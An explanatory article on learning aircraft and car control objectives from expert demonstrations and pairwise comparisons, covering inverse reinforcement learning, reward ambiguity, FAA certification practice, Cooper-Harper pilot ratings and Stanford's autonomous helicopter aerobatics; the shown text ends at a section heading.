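# Learning flight and vehicle control objectives from pilot and operator preferences

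## How a control objective is learned, and how aircraft systems are approved

An aircraft or car that steers itself needs a control objective, a rule or function that determines which vehicle behaviour is better. Engineers usually write it by hand. Since the late 1990s, researchers have also studied how to learn these objectives from experts, using either recordings of pilots and drivers (demonstrations) or an expert's choices between two behaviours shown side by side (comparisons). Aviation authorities developed their procedure for approving aircraft systems around requirements written by people, and a learned objective does not fit that procedure easily.

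Landing shows why anyone would want to learn a control objective. Passengers like a soft touchdown, and a pilot gets one by levelling off just above the runway, a manoeuvre called the flare, and letting the aircraft settle, which uses up runway. Test pilots who want the shortest possible landing put the aircraft down firmly instead. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA, 2023) warns that some manufacturers' tests bring the aircraft down at up to 480 feet per minute, with maximum braking as soon as possible afterwards. Landing data for everyday operations usually allow 1,500 feet, or seven seconds, between the start of the runway and touchdown. The extra runway needed for a soft landing also depends on how the pilot flies. According to the Flight Safety Foundation (2000), an approach flown 5 percent too fast lengthens the landing by 10 percent if the pilot puts the aircraft down normally,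 and by 30 percent if the pilot holds it off the ground while it loses the extra speed.

At every landing, a pilot decides how much extra runway to use for a softer touchdown, without putting a number on it. That decision is different on a short wet runway than on a long dry one. Anyone who writes the control objective by hand has to specify the tradeoff as a number.

### Weights written by hand

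In *Learning Interpretable Models of Aircraft Handling Behaviour by Reinforcement Learning*, Bewley, Lawry and Richards (2023) wrote a landing objective for a simulated fast jet, as a stand-in for a pilot's judgement. It adds up fifteen penalties at every timestep. The penalty is 0.1 for each unit of g-force, 0.025 for each unit of engine thrust, 2 for any gain in height, and 10 for contact with the ground before the runway, so one timestep of early ground contact counts as much as a hundred units of g-force. Bewley and his co-authors spent several hours adjusting this objective and two others until the simulated flying looked reasonable, and they give the "seeming arbitrariness" of that work as their reason for learning objectives instead. None of the fifteen terms measures how much runway the landing uses, so an engineer who cared about short landings would have to add a sixteenth and choose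 its weight relative to the others.

Hand-written objectives for driving have gone wrong in ways that are easier to see. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) scored two cars under each of nine published objectives. One car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination, and the other never leaves its parking space. Seven of the nine objectives gave the car that crashes the higher score. This can happen, for instance, if an objective awards one point per kilometre and deducts ten for a collision. On a 40-kilometre trip, the car that crashes halfway earns 20 points and loses 10, while the parked car scores zero.

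Knox and colleagues also calculated how often a car could crash before driving would score worse than staying parked under each objective. For all nine objectives, including one from a racing game, that crash rate was at least as high as their rough estimate for drunk 16- and 17-year-old American drivers. All eight research teams that described their design process to Knox and colleagues had adjusted the objective by trial and error until the car learned to drive acceptably. Weights found that way suit the situations the team happened to test, and their effect in other situations is unknown.

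### From an objective to behaviour

In reinforcement learning, the objective is called a reward function, which a program learns to maximise through repeated trials. Control engineers instead minimise a cost function, which is a reward function with the sign reversed. Either function scores a single step of behaviour, and the sum of the scores over a whole flight or drive is called the return.

To act on an objective, a vehicle needs a policy, which is a rule that turns its current state into a control action. Engineers can get a policy from an objective in two ways. The first is to plan on board. Many times during a manoeuvre, the vehicle's computer predicts where candidate plans would lead, scores each prediction with the objective, carries out the first part of the best plan, and starts again. The second is to train a policy beforehand. A learning algorithm tries a policy in a simulator,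 estimates its expected return under the objective, and changes the policy to raise that return, repeating this until the policy stops improving. Engineers then install only the finished policy in the vehicle.

The choice between on-board planning and a policy trained beforehand matters for approval. An on-board planner uses the objective in flight, as part of the aircraft's software, so changing a weight changes the next manoeuvre. If the policy is trained beforehand, the objective is used only on the ground, and a flaw in it affects the aircraft only through the behaviour the policy learned from it.

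### Learning from demonstrations

The most direct way to use a demonstration is behaviour cloning, which fits a policy to reproduce the expert's action in each recorded state. Inverse reinforcement learning instead infers the objective behind the actions. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, posed the problem as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes this approach as more generalisable than cloning, because it identifies the key features of the expert's trajectory rather than mimicking the actions. In a crosswind that the pilot never encountered, a copied policy gives the aircraft little guidance, whereas an aircraft with the pilot's objective can work out a new response.

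Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, had driving in mind, where it is hard to write down how the various aims should trade off. They assumed that the expert maximises a weighted sum of known features. For a landing, the procedure runs roughly like this:

1. Engineers choose the features, say sink rate at touchdown and runway used.
2. They record an expert's landings and average each feature. Suppose the averages are 120 feet per minute and 1,600 feet.
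3. The algorithm guesses a set of weights and finds the policy that is best under them. Suppose that policy touches down at 400 feet per minute after 1,100 feet.
4. The policy lands harder and shorter than the expert does, so the algorithm raises the penalty on sink rate relative to the penalty on distance.
5. It repeats steps 3 and 4 until the policy's averages match the expert's.

Written out, with $\phi$ for the features, $w$ for the weights and $\gamma$ for a factor that discounts later moments, the reward is $R = w^{\top}\phi$ and the condition for stopping, as *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives it, is

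$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \phi(s_t,a_t)\Big] = \mathbb{E}_{\text{policy for } w}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \phi(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

Step 3 takes the most computation because each new guess at the weights requires solving a new control problem. Newer versions replace the weighted sum with a neural network. According to the survey *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025), the first of these trains the network to assign low cost to the expert's trajectories and higher cost to others, alternating between improving the cost function and improving the policy.

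Some early methods ran into trouble because they required the expert's demonstration to beat every alternative by a fixed margin. The review *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) repeats the criticism that real demonstrations are noisy and sometimes poor, and that the chosen features always miss something the expert cared about. Many later methods assume only that an expert chooses the better action more often than the worse one.

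### Learning from comparisons

Learning from comparisons rests on the same assumption, but the expert watches two simulated landings and picks one instead of flying. Bewley and colleagues cite experimental evidence that people find relative judgements easier than absolute scores and vary less when making them, and that choosing takes less effort than demonstrating. On this view, pilots can recognise good handling but cannot always explain why it is good.

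To turn choices into an objective, researchers need a model of how the choices come about. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, from 1952. If landing A has return $G_A$ and landing B has return $G_B$, the probability that the expert picks A is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(G_A - G_B)/\beta}}.$$

The temperature $\beta$ sets how error-prone the expert is. If two landings have returns of 5 and 3 and the temperature is 1, the model predicts that the expert will choose the first with probability $1/(1 + e^{-2})$, or about 88 percent. At a temperature of 4, this probability drops to 62 percent. As the temperature approaches zero, it approaches 100 percent.

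During fitting, the choices are known but the returns are not, so the algorithm looks for the reward function that makes the recorded choices most probable. Each choice adds a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it. If the expert picks the landing with return 5, the penalty is 0.13. If the expert picks the other landing, the penalty is 2.13, which pushes the algorithm to revise its scores. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, describes this fitting as logistic regression on reward differences. A reward function fitted this way is called a preference-learned objective.

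The model is a simplification. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists its assumptions and notes that real data often violate them. Preferences must be transitive, so a pilot who ranks A over B and B over C must rank A over C. A single number must capture everything the pilot values. Choices must also be independent of one another and of who is choosing. If one captain likes a firm touchdown and another likes a long float, pooling their answers violates this last condition, and the fitted objective may describe a landing that neither of them wants.

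### Different objectives, the same data

Even if every assumption holds, more than one objective fits the data equally well. Adding 100 to both returns in the example makes them 105 and 103, but the model still predicts 88 percent because the formula uses only their difference. Multiplying both returns and the temperature by ten also leaves the prediction unchanged. *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026) fixes the added constant by forcing all scores to sum to zero, but this is a convention and adds no knowledge about the expert. A learned score of 5 is therefore not a pass mark. Missing comparisons can leave the objective even less determined. As *ResponseRank* (2025) explains, comparisons determine the scores of a fixed set of items, up to an added constant, only if they link all the items together. If pilots compare calm landings only with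 calm ones and gusty landings only with gusty ones, their choices do not determine how a calm landing ranks against a gusty one.

Demonstrations have the same weakness, because an objective that assigns zero to everything makes every policy optimal, including the expert's. Recording more demonstrations does not fix this. In *Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) restate Russell's 1998 observation that even perfect information about optimal behaviour does not determine the reward. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also finds that several reward functions typically fit the data, no matter how much data there is.

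Some of this ambiguity is harmless, since adding 100 to every landing's score changes no decision. Other ambiguity becomes dangerous when conditions change. Suppose a pilot demonstrates fifty soft landings, all on long dry runways. These landings fit an objective that rewards only softness, but they also fit one that rewards softness and heavily penalises stopping with less than 1,000 feet of runway to spare, because the penalty never applied on those runways. On a short wet runway, a controller using the first objective would float along the runway to touch down softly, while one using the second would touch down firmly and brake.

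The remedy is to observe the expert in situations where the candidate objectives call for different actions. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds on results showing that demonstrations under as few as two sufficiently different dynamics (how the vehicle and its surroundings respond to the controls) can resolve the ambiguity. Those results hold for a standard model in which the expert's choices are slightly random. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) considers a second approach, combining kinds of data that carry complementary information. That seems promising for flight, because a pilot can compare two bad landings that no pilot would agree to demonstrate.

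### How aircraft systems are approved

Approving an aircraft system starts with assessing what could happen if it goes wrong. A failure condition is a state that affects the aircraft or the people in or near it, and to which one or more failures or errors have contributed. For large (transport category) aeroplanes, the FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), a rule in force since September 2024, requires more severe failure conditions to be rarer. An accompanying circular, the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), gives the probability figures. Industry guidelines use the same severity classes to assign a development assurance level (DAL), a grade from A to E that sets how rigorous the development must be.

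| Failure condition | Typical effect | Probability per flight hour | Usual DAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No target | E |
| Minor | Slight loss of safety margin, some discomfort | About 10⁻³ or less | D |
| Major | Significant loss of margin, possibly injuries | About 10⁻⁵ or less | C |
| Hazardous | Large loss of margin, serious or fatal injury to a few people | About 10⁻⁷ or less | B |
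| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | About 10⁻⁹ or less | A |

A fleet of a thousand aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would take more than three centuries to fly a billion hours. The rule also requires that no single failure cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is. An automatic landing function could appear in most rows of the table, with effects ranging from a jolt that passengers complain about, which is minor, to flying into the ground short of the runway, which is catastrophic.

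Such targets suit parts that break. The FAA distinguishes a failure, where a part stops working as intended, from an error, which may be a mistake in the requirements, design or implementation. A badly chosen weight in a landing objective is an error. The computer runs correctly, but the weight is wrong from the first flight and does harm whenever conditions make it matter. Engineers can catch errors in simple systems by testing them exhaustively, but complex systems have too many states for that. The FAA therefore lets applicants rely on development assurance, which is planned, systematic work that gives adequate confidence that the developers have found and corrected their errors. This work is more rigorous when the possible effects are worse.

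The circular offers one means of compliance, and applicants may propose others. A means of compliance is a method the authority accepts for showing that a rule is met. The circular refers to industry documents for the details. SAE International's *Guidelines for Development of Civil Aircraft and Systems* (2023), known as ARP4754B, covers aircraft and systems and refers developers to the standard DO-178C for software. The FAA's *Development of Civil Aircraft and Systems* (2011) recognises the previous edition, ARP4754A, as an acceptable method.

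Development assurance rests on validation, which shows that the requirements are correct and complete, and verification, which shows that the product meets them. Suppose a requirement limits the sink rate at touchdown to 180 feet per minute and the touchdown point to 1,500 feet past the start of the runway. Engineers verify the system by measuring both over many landings. To validate the requirement, they must ask whether 180 feet per minute is the right limit, whether 1,500 feet makes sense on a short wet runway, and whether the requirement should also account for crosswind.

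Machine learning disrupts this arrangement. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper by a mainly French group of aerospace, rail and car engineers, observes that data essentially determine the behaviour of a learned component, whereas instructions determine that of ordinary software. The analysis covers only supervised learning (learning from labelled examples) that ends before the system enters service. This includes fitting an objective to a fixed batch of comparisons, but not training a policy by reinforcement learning.

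Engineers can still verify a policy fairly well when its objective is learned, because they can measure whether it earns a high return under that objective. Validation is harder, because it requires checking that the objective itself correctly states what is wanted. A reviewer can dispute a sink-rate limit of 180 feet per minute, but has little basis for disputing a fitted weight of 0.37 on sink rate, and other weights might have explained the pilots' choices equally well. The pilots can't provide an independent check, because the weights were derived from their judgement, so it is unclear who should validate the objective.

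## Pilot ratings as the basis of flying-qualities requirements

Engineers were turning pilots' opinions into control requirements long before anyone used machine learning to do it. These opinions concern an aircraft's handling qualities (also called flying qualities), the characteristics that determine how easily and precisely a pilot can carry out the aircraft's tasks. The NASA report *The Use of Pilot Rating in the Evaluation of Aircraft Handling Qualities* (Cooper and Harper, 1969) gave test pilots a scale from 1 to 10 for rating these qualities. The scale still appeared in Defense Acquisition Magazine (2025).

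Cooper and Harper rely on pilot ratings because measured performance may not show how differently two aircraft handle. A pilot can get much the same performance from both by working harder in the worse one. Engineers who relied on measurements would also have to decide how to weigh one task against another, and performance against the pilot's effort. Anyone who writes the weights of a landing objective by hand faces the same problem. In Cooper and Harper's method, the pilot does the weighing and reports the result as a rating.

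### The rating scale

Before the flight, engineers and pilots agree on a task and on two standards of performance, desired and adequate. Cooper and Harper measure a landing by the vertical speed at touchdown and the distance from the intended touchdown point. Suppose a landing counts as adequate within 500 feet of that point at no more than 300 feet per minute, and as desired within 250 feet at no more than 180 feet per minute. After flying the task, the pilot makes up to three decisions:

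1. Is the aircraft controllable? If the pilot would lose control during some part of the task, the rating is 10.
2. Can the pilot achieve adequate performance with a tolerable workload? If not, the rating is 7, 8 or 9.
3. Is the aircraft satisfactory without improvement? If not, the rating is 4, 5 or 6. If it is, the rating is 1, 2 or 3.

The pilot then uses short descriptions to choose a number within the group. Most of these descriptions refer to compensation, the extra effort and attention a pilot needs to make up for the aircraft's deficiencies.

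| Rating | Aircraft | Demands on the pilot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Excellent | Compensation not a factor for desired performance |
| 2 | Good, negligible deficiencies | Compensation not a factor for desired performance |
| 3 | Fair, some mildly unpleasant deficiencies | Minimal compensation for desired performance |
| 4 | Minor but annoying deficiencies | Moderate compensation for desired performance |
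| 5 | Moderately objectionable deficiencies | Considerable compensation for adequate performance |
| 6 | Very objectionable but tolerable deficiencies | Extensive compensation for adequate performance |
| 7 | Major deficiencies | Adequate performance out of reach, control not in question |
| 8 | Major deficiencies | Considerable compensation to keep control |
| 9 | Major deficiencies | Intense compensation to keep control |
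| 10 | Major deficiencies | Loss of control during part of the task |

A pilot who has to work considerably to touch down within 500 feet, and can't reliably manage 250, would give a 5.

The decisions arose from problems with earlier scales. Cooper's original scale mixed normal flight with emergencies, and it labelled a rating of 10 "unprintable", for motions that might be too violent for the pilot to escape. A scale from the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory, where Harper worked, confused some pilots by using "fair" for two grades and "bad" for two more.

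### From ratings to a numerical limit

The two boundaries on the scale that engineers use most are 3½, which separates satisfactory aircraft from those that need improvement, and 6½, which separates tolerable aircraft from unacceptable ones. Engineers can find where the ratings cross these boundaries by varying one characteristic of an aircraft and collecting ratings at each setting.

Take the way an aircraft's nose bobs up and down after a gust or a sharp pull on the stick. Engineers call this motion the short period, and the USAF Test Pilot School's *Dynamics* (1988) lists it as one of two characteristic longitudinal motions of a simple aircraft. Its frequency is how fast the nose bobs, and its damping ratio, $\zeta$, determines how fast the bobbing dies away. Each swing is smaller than the one a full cycle earlier by the factor

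$$e^{-2\pi\zeta/\sqrt{1-\zeta^2}}.$$

At a damping ratio of 0.2, each swing is 28 percent of the last, and at 0.4 it is 6 percent. Suppose pilots rate an aircraft 7 at a damping ratio of 0.2, 5 at 0.3 and 3 at 0.4. The limit for a tolerable aircraft then lies between 0.2 and 0.3, and the limit for a satisfactory one between 0.3 and 0.4. Cooper and Harper treat the ratings only as an order, since the steps between them may not be equal, so engineers would have to test damping ratios in between to find a more exact limit. They could then write a requirement such as "the damping ratio shall be at least 0.35". Repeating the tests at other frequencies gives a boundary on a chart of frequency against damping. *Handling Qualities*, a handbook chapter from the Society of Flight Test Engineers, includes a chart of the combinations pilots consider best.

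The military flying-qualities specifications contain limits of this kind. The U.S. Military's *Flying Qualities of Piloted Airplanes* (1980) is meant to apply however a manufacturer builds the flight control system. *Background Information and User Guide for MIL-F-8785C* (Moorhouse and Woodcock, 1982) explains what had changed since the specification's previous edition and presents the supporting data, so a manufacturer who thought a limit was wrong could look up the evidence for it.

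Civil aviation engineers do something similar for buffet, the shaking that begins when air stops flowing smoothly over the aircraft. Manufacturers of fast or high-flying airliners have to establish the speeds, weights and altitudes at which buffet starts, but no fixed level of shaking counts as the start. A draft revision of the FAA's *Flight Test Guide for Certification of Transport Category Airplanes* therefore allows the start to be determined by a pilot's judgement, or by a measurement that agrees with it. Some applicants have used an acceleration of ±0.05 g. The FAA warns that the right figure differs between aircraft and may depend on the accelerometer, so applicants should first check theirs against a pilot's assessment.

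Limits on single characteristics have a weakness that Cooper and Harper already recognised. Researchers usually derive each limit using an aircraft that is otherwise satisfactory, but a real aircraft may be mediocre in several respects at once. Engineers also cannot predict the overall rating by simply adding a deficiency in pitch to one in roll. Learned objectives that are weighted sums of features, as in Abbeel and Ng's method, may have the same problem because they assume that such contributions add up.

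### Why pilots disagree

Cooper and Harper usually trace large disagreements between pilots to poor preparation of the experiment. For example, one pilot may rate only the landing just flown, while another allows for the turbulence expected in real flight. They recommend a written briefing that specifies the task, the conditions and what the rating applies to. Pilots give their ratings on the spot and explain them in comments, with a questionnaire to ensure they cover every suspected problem. Half ratings such as 4½ are allowed, but Cooper and Harper discourage 3½, 6½ and 9½ because these fall between the scale's main categories and let the pilot avoid choosing one.

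Cooper and Harper pay more attention to who the pilots are than to how many take part. As a rule, each pilot judges the aircraft by his or her own skill, and the experimenters study the effect of skill by choosing pilots of differing ability. A pilot's employer can matter too. One airline pilot rated several aircraft 5 or 6 for the landing approach, which counts as tolerable, and later remarked that his airline would accept nothing worse than 4½. Cooper and Harper concluded that his ratings expressed his own opinion, while his later remark expressed that of the airline's management. Anyone who collects comparisons from airline pilots has to decide whether to ask for the pilot's own opinion or the management's.

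A pilot's familiarity with an aircraft can greatly change the rating. In *Development and Evaluation of Mission Task Elements for Certification of Aircraft*, Hoffler, Duerksen and colleagues (2023) used a simulated electric aircraft that takes off vertically and then flies on its wings. An FAA test pilot with experience of both aeroplanes and helicopters tried to slow it to a hover and land in a 17-knot crosswind, and declared it uncontrollable, which would be a 10 on the scale. After some instruction and practice, the pilot could manage the landing, although it was still difficult. The team concluded that pilots need proper training on an unfamiliar aircraft before they evaluate it.

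Precisely defined tasks reduce the scatter, but they can also hide faults. In the same simulator, pilots began an emergency descent from a climb at about 80 knots. Nothing unusual happened if they pushed the nose down and commanded zero speed a second later. If they reversed the order, the aircraft pitched violently nose-down as it slowed through 60 knots, and on one run the pilot hit the emergency stop. A script that specified the first order would not have exposed the problem, so Hoffler and colleagues recommend letting pilots vary their inputs.

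When ratings still differ, averaging them is risky. If three pilots give a 3 and a fourth gives a 7, the average is 4, "minor but annoying deficiencies", although the fourth pilot could not do the task adequately. Hoffler's team wants the pilots to discuss the difference until they agree, and gives an example in which four pilots test an acceleration in level flight. Three have no trouble, but for the fourth the aircraft suddenly dives 150 feet before recovering. In one version, the fourth pilot happened to accelerate slightly faster and the controls reached their limit, so the aircraft fails. In the other, the fourth pilot probably flew through the wake of a large aircraft, so the test aircraft passes. The results are identical in both versions, so no statistical analysis of them could distinguish the two. The problem is worse for an algorithm that fits an objective to pooled comparisons,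 because the Bradley-Terry model treats a lone dissenting answer as a random error.

### Ratings as certification evidence

Pilots' ratings can also count directly when a manufacturer applies for approval. Software shapes how an airliner with electronic flight controls responds to the stick, and the FAA considers many of its older stability requirements inadequate or unsuitable for such aircraft. The 2018 edition of the FAA's *Flight Test Guide* therefore includes a handling-qualities rating method. Test pilots fly tasks such as a precision touchdown and rate the aircraft's handling as satisfactory (1 to 3 on the Cooper-Harper scale), adequate (4 to 6) or controllable (7 to 8).

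The level of handling the FAA requires depends on how likely the situation is. Applicants calculate this likelihood by multiplying the probabilities of a given control-system failure, of being in a given part of the flight envelope (the range of speeds, angles and loads the aircraft might reach) and of a given level of turbulence. When nothing has failed and the aircraft is in the normal part of its envelope, its handling must be satisfactory in light turbulence, adequate in moderate turbulence and at least controllable in severe turbulence.

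For a failure with a probability of $10^{-6}$ in the normal part of the envelope, adequate handling is enough in light turbulence. The FAA puts the probability of moderate turbulence at $10^{-3}$, so the combined probability is $10^{-6} \times 10^{-3} = 10^{-9}$, and the aircraft need only be controllable. With severe turbulence, at $10^{-5}$, the combined probability drops to $10^{-11}$. That is below the FAA's cut-off of $10^{-9}$, so the applicant can leave this case out.

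In this method, the pilot judges only how the aircraft handles, and the FAA decides how good the handling must be. Cooper and Harper had recommended the same division of labour, with the pilot rating a failed system as if the failure lasted for the whole task and someone else accounting for how rarely such failures happen.

There is still disagreement about whether pilot ratings are suitable for certification. A military test pilot represents the customer and reports how good an aircraft is for its mission, whereas a civil authority only needs to know whether it meets the rules. One rule for small aeroplanes is that flying them must not require "exceptional piloting skill, alertness, or strength". Hoffler's team proposed that an aircraft rated 4 or better clearly meets this rule, one rated 5 or 6 may or may not, and one rated 7 or worse normally does not. The FAA's method for airliners is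 stricter about ordinary flight in light turbulence, where a rating of 4 would fail.

The team could not agree on its own proposal. A member with long experience of applying for FAA approval thought the ratings would add cost and delay without settling anything, while one with a military background wanted to use them much as the armed forces do. The pandemic cut the planned three weeks of simulator evaluation to one, and the team never tested the proposal. In Europe, *Guidance on VTOL Flight Control Handling Qualities Verification* (2024), from the aviation standards body EUROCAE, supports the use of a modified rating method for aircraft that take off vertically. EUROCAE lists test manoeuvres that cover the method's flight conditions.

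### Requirements and learned objectives

Flying-qualities limits and preference-learned objectives both start from pilots' judgement, but the limits are much easier for an outsider to challenge. The requirement "The damping ratio shall be at least 0.35" sets a limit on a quantity engineers can measure. A critic can ask why the limit isn't 0.30, look at the ratings and comments on either side of it, and object that the test aircraft was much lighter than the one now under review. If the critic is right, the authority can change that limit and leave the others alone. A fitted weight in a preference-learned objective depends on all the comparisons and on the other weights, so it cannot be traced to a particular pilot's remark.

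Ratings also provide a threshold for acceptability, which comparisons lack. Cooper and Harper wanted pilots to judge each aircraft against its task, not against the last one flown. They considered adding a separate scale for relative judgements but dropped it because they feared it would confuse people. However, pilots probably find rating harder than comparing, based on the evidence Bewley and colleagues cite.

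Short requirements, such as a minimum damping ratio and a maximum sink rate, also leave out how much runway a controller should give up for a softer touchdown and how that should change when the runway is wet. The Cooper-Harper scale measures how hard a pilot has to work, so it is of little use for an aircraft that lands itself. Someone still has to specify how that aircraft should fly, and one way is for a pilot to fly the manoeuvre while engineers record it.

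## Stanford's helicopter: aerobatics learned from a pilot's demonstrations

Between 2006 and 2010, researchers at Stanford University recorded expert pilots flying a model helicopter and used the recordings to train a computer to fly aerobatics. The helicopter was a hobbyist's competition model about 1.4 metres long. The computer sent commands by radio from the ground, and it had control only while a safety pilot held down a switch on the transmitter.

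Other researchers had tried behaviour cloning on a small aeroplane. *The Ultimate Pilot Program*, in Communications of the ACM, reports that the resulting policies failed badly whenever a disturbance put the aircraft into a state that wasn't in the recordings. The Stanford group instead used its pilots' flights to learn how the helicopter responds to its controls and what a good manoeuvre looks like.

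### Weights adjusted by hand

In *An Application of Reinforcement Learning to Aerobatic Helicopter Flight*, Abbeel, Coates and colleagues (2006) reported the first autonomous flights of four manoeuvres on a real helicopter: a forward flip, a sideways roll and two kinds of funnel. In a funnel, the helicopter flies sideways around a circle, steeply tilted, with either its tail or its nose pointing at the centre.

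To plan such a manoeuvre, the computer needs a dynamics model, a set of equations that predict the helicopter's accelerations from its current motion and the control inputs. A learning program that explored the controls by itself would have crashed the helicopter, so the pilot provided the data. For the flips and rolls, the pilot spent five minutes moving each control back and forth at different speeds, and the researchers fitted the model to the recording. The pilot kept the helicopter upright throughout, because the sensors were less accurate upside down. The model still worked for inverted flight because, apart from gravity, the forces on the helicopter's body don't depend on which way up it is.

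The pilot also helped with the reward function, which had 24 features, including squared errors in position, speed and orientation, and squared changes in the control inputs from one moment to the next. The team recorded a flight and ran Abbeel and Ng's inverse reinforcement learning algorithm on it, but many of the weights the algorithm tried were unsafe to fly. The researchers therefore adjusted the weights by hand. They still compared the results with the pilot's flying, and raised or lowered the weights for the features that differed most.

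For the flip, the researchers spent about an hour choosing weights by hand, until the controller could flip indefinitely in the simulator. The real helicopter oscillated under this controller, but not when the pilot flew the flips, so they increased the penalty on changes in the control inputs to get the final controller. They used inverse reinforcement learning to decide which weight to change and in which direction, but set the values by hand. They used the final weights for the roll as well.

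The funnels were very accurate, with a typical (root-mean-square) position error of 1.5 metres over twelve circuits of a circle with a radius of 5 metres. Expert pilots can match that accuracy for one or two circuits at most. However, Abbeel, Coates and Ng (2010) later described the flips and rolls as novice-level, in *Autonomous Helicopter Aerobatics through Apprenticeship Learning*.

One reason was that the researchers had also written the target trajectory by hand, specifying the position, speed and orientation the helicopter should have at each moment. Their extensive attempts to do the same for the tic-toc all failed. In this manoeuvre, the helicopter pitches rapidly backward and forward with its tail towards the ground, like an upside-down clock pendulum. Its angle, movement and thrust depend on one another so closely that it is extremely hard to write a trajectory the helicopter can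 fly.

### Inferring what the pilot meant to fly

In *Learning for Control from Multiple Demonstrations*, Coates, Abbeel and Ng (2008) derived the target trajectory from the pilot's demonstrations instead. Even an expert makes mistakes in aerobatics, but the mistakes tend to differ between attempts. The researchers therefore treated each demonstration as a flawed copy of the one trajectory the pilot intended to fly, and wrote an algorithm to infer it. Stanford University dates the first flights learned from multiple demonstrations to September 2007.

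The 2010 paper sets out the full procedure:

1. The pilot flies for about 20 minutes, and the researchers fit a rough dynamics model to the data. They can reuse this model for every manoeuvre.
2. The pilot demonstrates the new manoeuvre about ten times, and the researchers keep the five or so best attempts.
3. The algorithm infers the intended trajectory.
4. The researchers fit a more accurate dynamics model for this manoeuvre alone.
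5. They choose a reward function that penalises departures from the intended trajectory, and the computer works out a controller.
6. The helicopter flies. If the result isn't good enough, the researchers add the new flight data to the dynamics model and compute the controller again.

Averaging the five demonstrations moment by moment would mix different stages of the manoeuvre, because the pilot never flies it at quite the same pace twice. One second into a flip, the helicopter may be upside down in one recording and still on its side in another.

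Even if the timing matched perfectly, averaging could still go wrong, because the average of two possible flights may be physically impossible. Suppose a helicopter holds its height in two recordings. In the first it doesn't bank, which takes thrust equal to its weight. In the second it banks 60 degrees, which takes thrust of twice its weight. The average is a 30-degree bank with thrust of 1.5 times the weight. The upward part of that thrust is about 1.3 times the weight, so the helicopter would accelerate upward, although the averaged recording shows it flying level.

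The algorithm deals with both problems by assuming that the recordings came about in a particular way:

$$z_{t+1} = f(z_t) + b_t + \text{noise}, \qquad y^k_j = z_{\tau^k_j} + d^k_j + \text{noise}.$$

Here $z_t$ is the intended state of the helicopter and its controls at moment $t$. The first equation requires the intended trajectory to follow the rough dynamics model $f$, apart from noise and a slowly changing correction $b_t$ for the model's errors. In the second equation, $y^k_j$ is the state recorded at moment $j$ of demonstration $k$, and $\tau^k_j$ is the matching moment of the intended trajectory. For each recorded step, $\tau$ moves forward by one, two or three steps, which accounts for the pilot flying some parts faster than others. The term $d^k_j$ accounts for gradual drift, since even experts find it hard to keep an aerobatic helicopter over one spot.

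The researchers could add a pilot's advice as extra data. For flips, they specified that the helicopter should stay in the same place, with a margin for error because no helicopter can flip perfectly on the spot.

The trajectory, the timing and the amount of noise are all unknown, and each depends on the others. The algorithm therefore estimates them in turn, using a statistical procedure called expectation-maximisation:

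1. Spread each demonstration evenly along the intended trajectory and assume default amounts of noise.
2. Find the most probable trajectory under those assumptions. A method called a Kalman smoother balances the dynamics model's predictions against the recordings, giving less influence to whichever is noisier.
3. Estimate the noise again from how far the predictions and recordings depart from that trajectory.
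4. Match each demonstration to the new trajectory again by dynamic time warping, a technique that speech researchers use to line up words spoken at different speeds.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the estimates settle.

This procedure does not guarantee the best possible answer, but it worked well in the experiments. The loops it inferred were rounder and more consistent than those the pilot had flown, although nobody had specified that loops should be round.

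Matching the demonstrations in time also improved the dynamics model. During the first 40 seconds of one aerobatic routine, the rough model's predictions of vertical acceleration were wrong by about 1 to 2 g, partly because it ignores the air that the helicopter sets moving. That airflow is hard to measure, but it has much the same effect each time the helicopter flies the same trajectory. The researchers therefore fitted a separate model for each moment $t$, giving data from moment $t'$ a weight of $e^{-(t-t')^2/\sigma^2}$, where $\sigma$ sets how quickly the weight falls as the two moments get further apart.

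The method assumes that the pilot's mistakes vary between demonstrations. If a pilot lost two metres of height at the bottom of every loop, the algorithm would treat the loss as intended. The researchers decided in advance that drift was accidental, so the algorithm would tend to remove it even if the pilot had drifted for a good reason. Their own preferences also influenced the objective, because they picked the five best demonstrations out of ten.

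### Results and the comparison with the pilot

With this method, the group could teach the helicopter a new manoeuvre in less than an hour. The computer flew flips, rolls, loops and two complete airshows, each with about a dozen manoeuvres in rapid succession. It flew the learned tic-toc on the first attempt. In rolls, the helicopter's position had a standard deviation of about 2.3 metres, compared with 4.6 metres when it followed the earlier hand-written trajectory, and it used less thrust. In the first airshow, the typical position error fell from 3.29 metres on the first attempt to 1.75 metres after the researchers added data from the computer's own flights.

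The computer usually followed the intended trajectory more consistently than the pilot. This comparison gives the computer an advantage, because the researchers designed its controller to follow that trajectory, while the pilot flew before the algorithm had inferred it. The pilot also agreed that the computer flew better than the demonstrations, which matters more, though it is one person's opinion.

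Abbeel and colleagues also found that a fairly wide range of reward functions worked well once they had a good target trajectory. They think this is because the inferred trajectory was very close to one the helicopter could fly. When a target is flyable, the controller can make every error small at once, so the relative weights on the errors hardly matter. But a helicopter can't flip exactly in place, so if the target requires that, the controller has to accept some errors, and the weights determine which errors those are.

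This makes the objective easier to review than a list of fitted weights, because a pilot can look at the intended height, speed and orientation at each moment and object to any of them. But landing an airliner would require different targets for different winds, aircraft weights and runways.

### When the best demonstration is the wrong target

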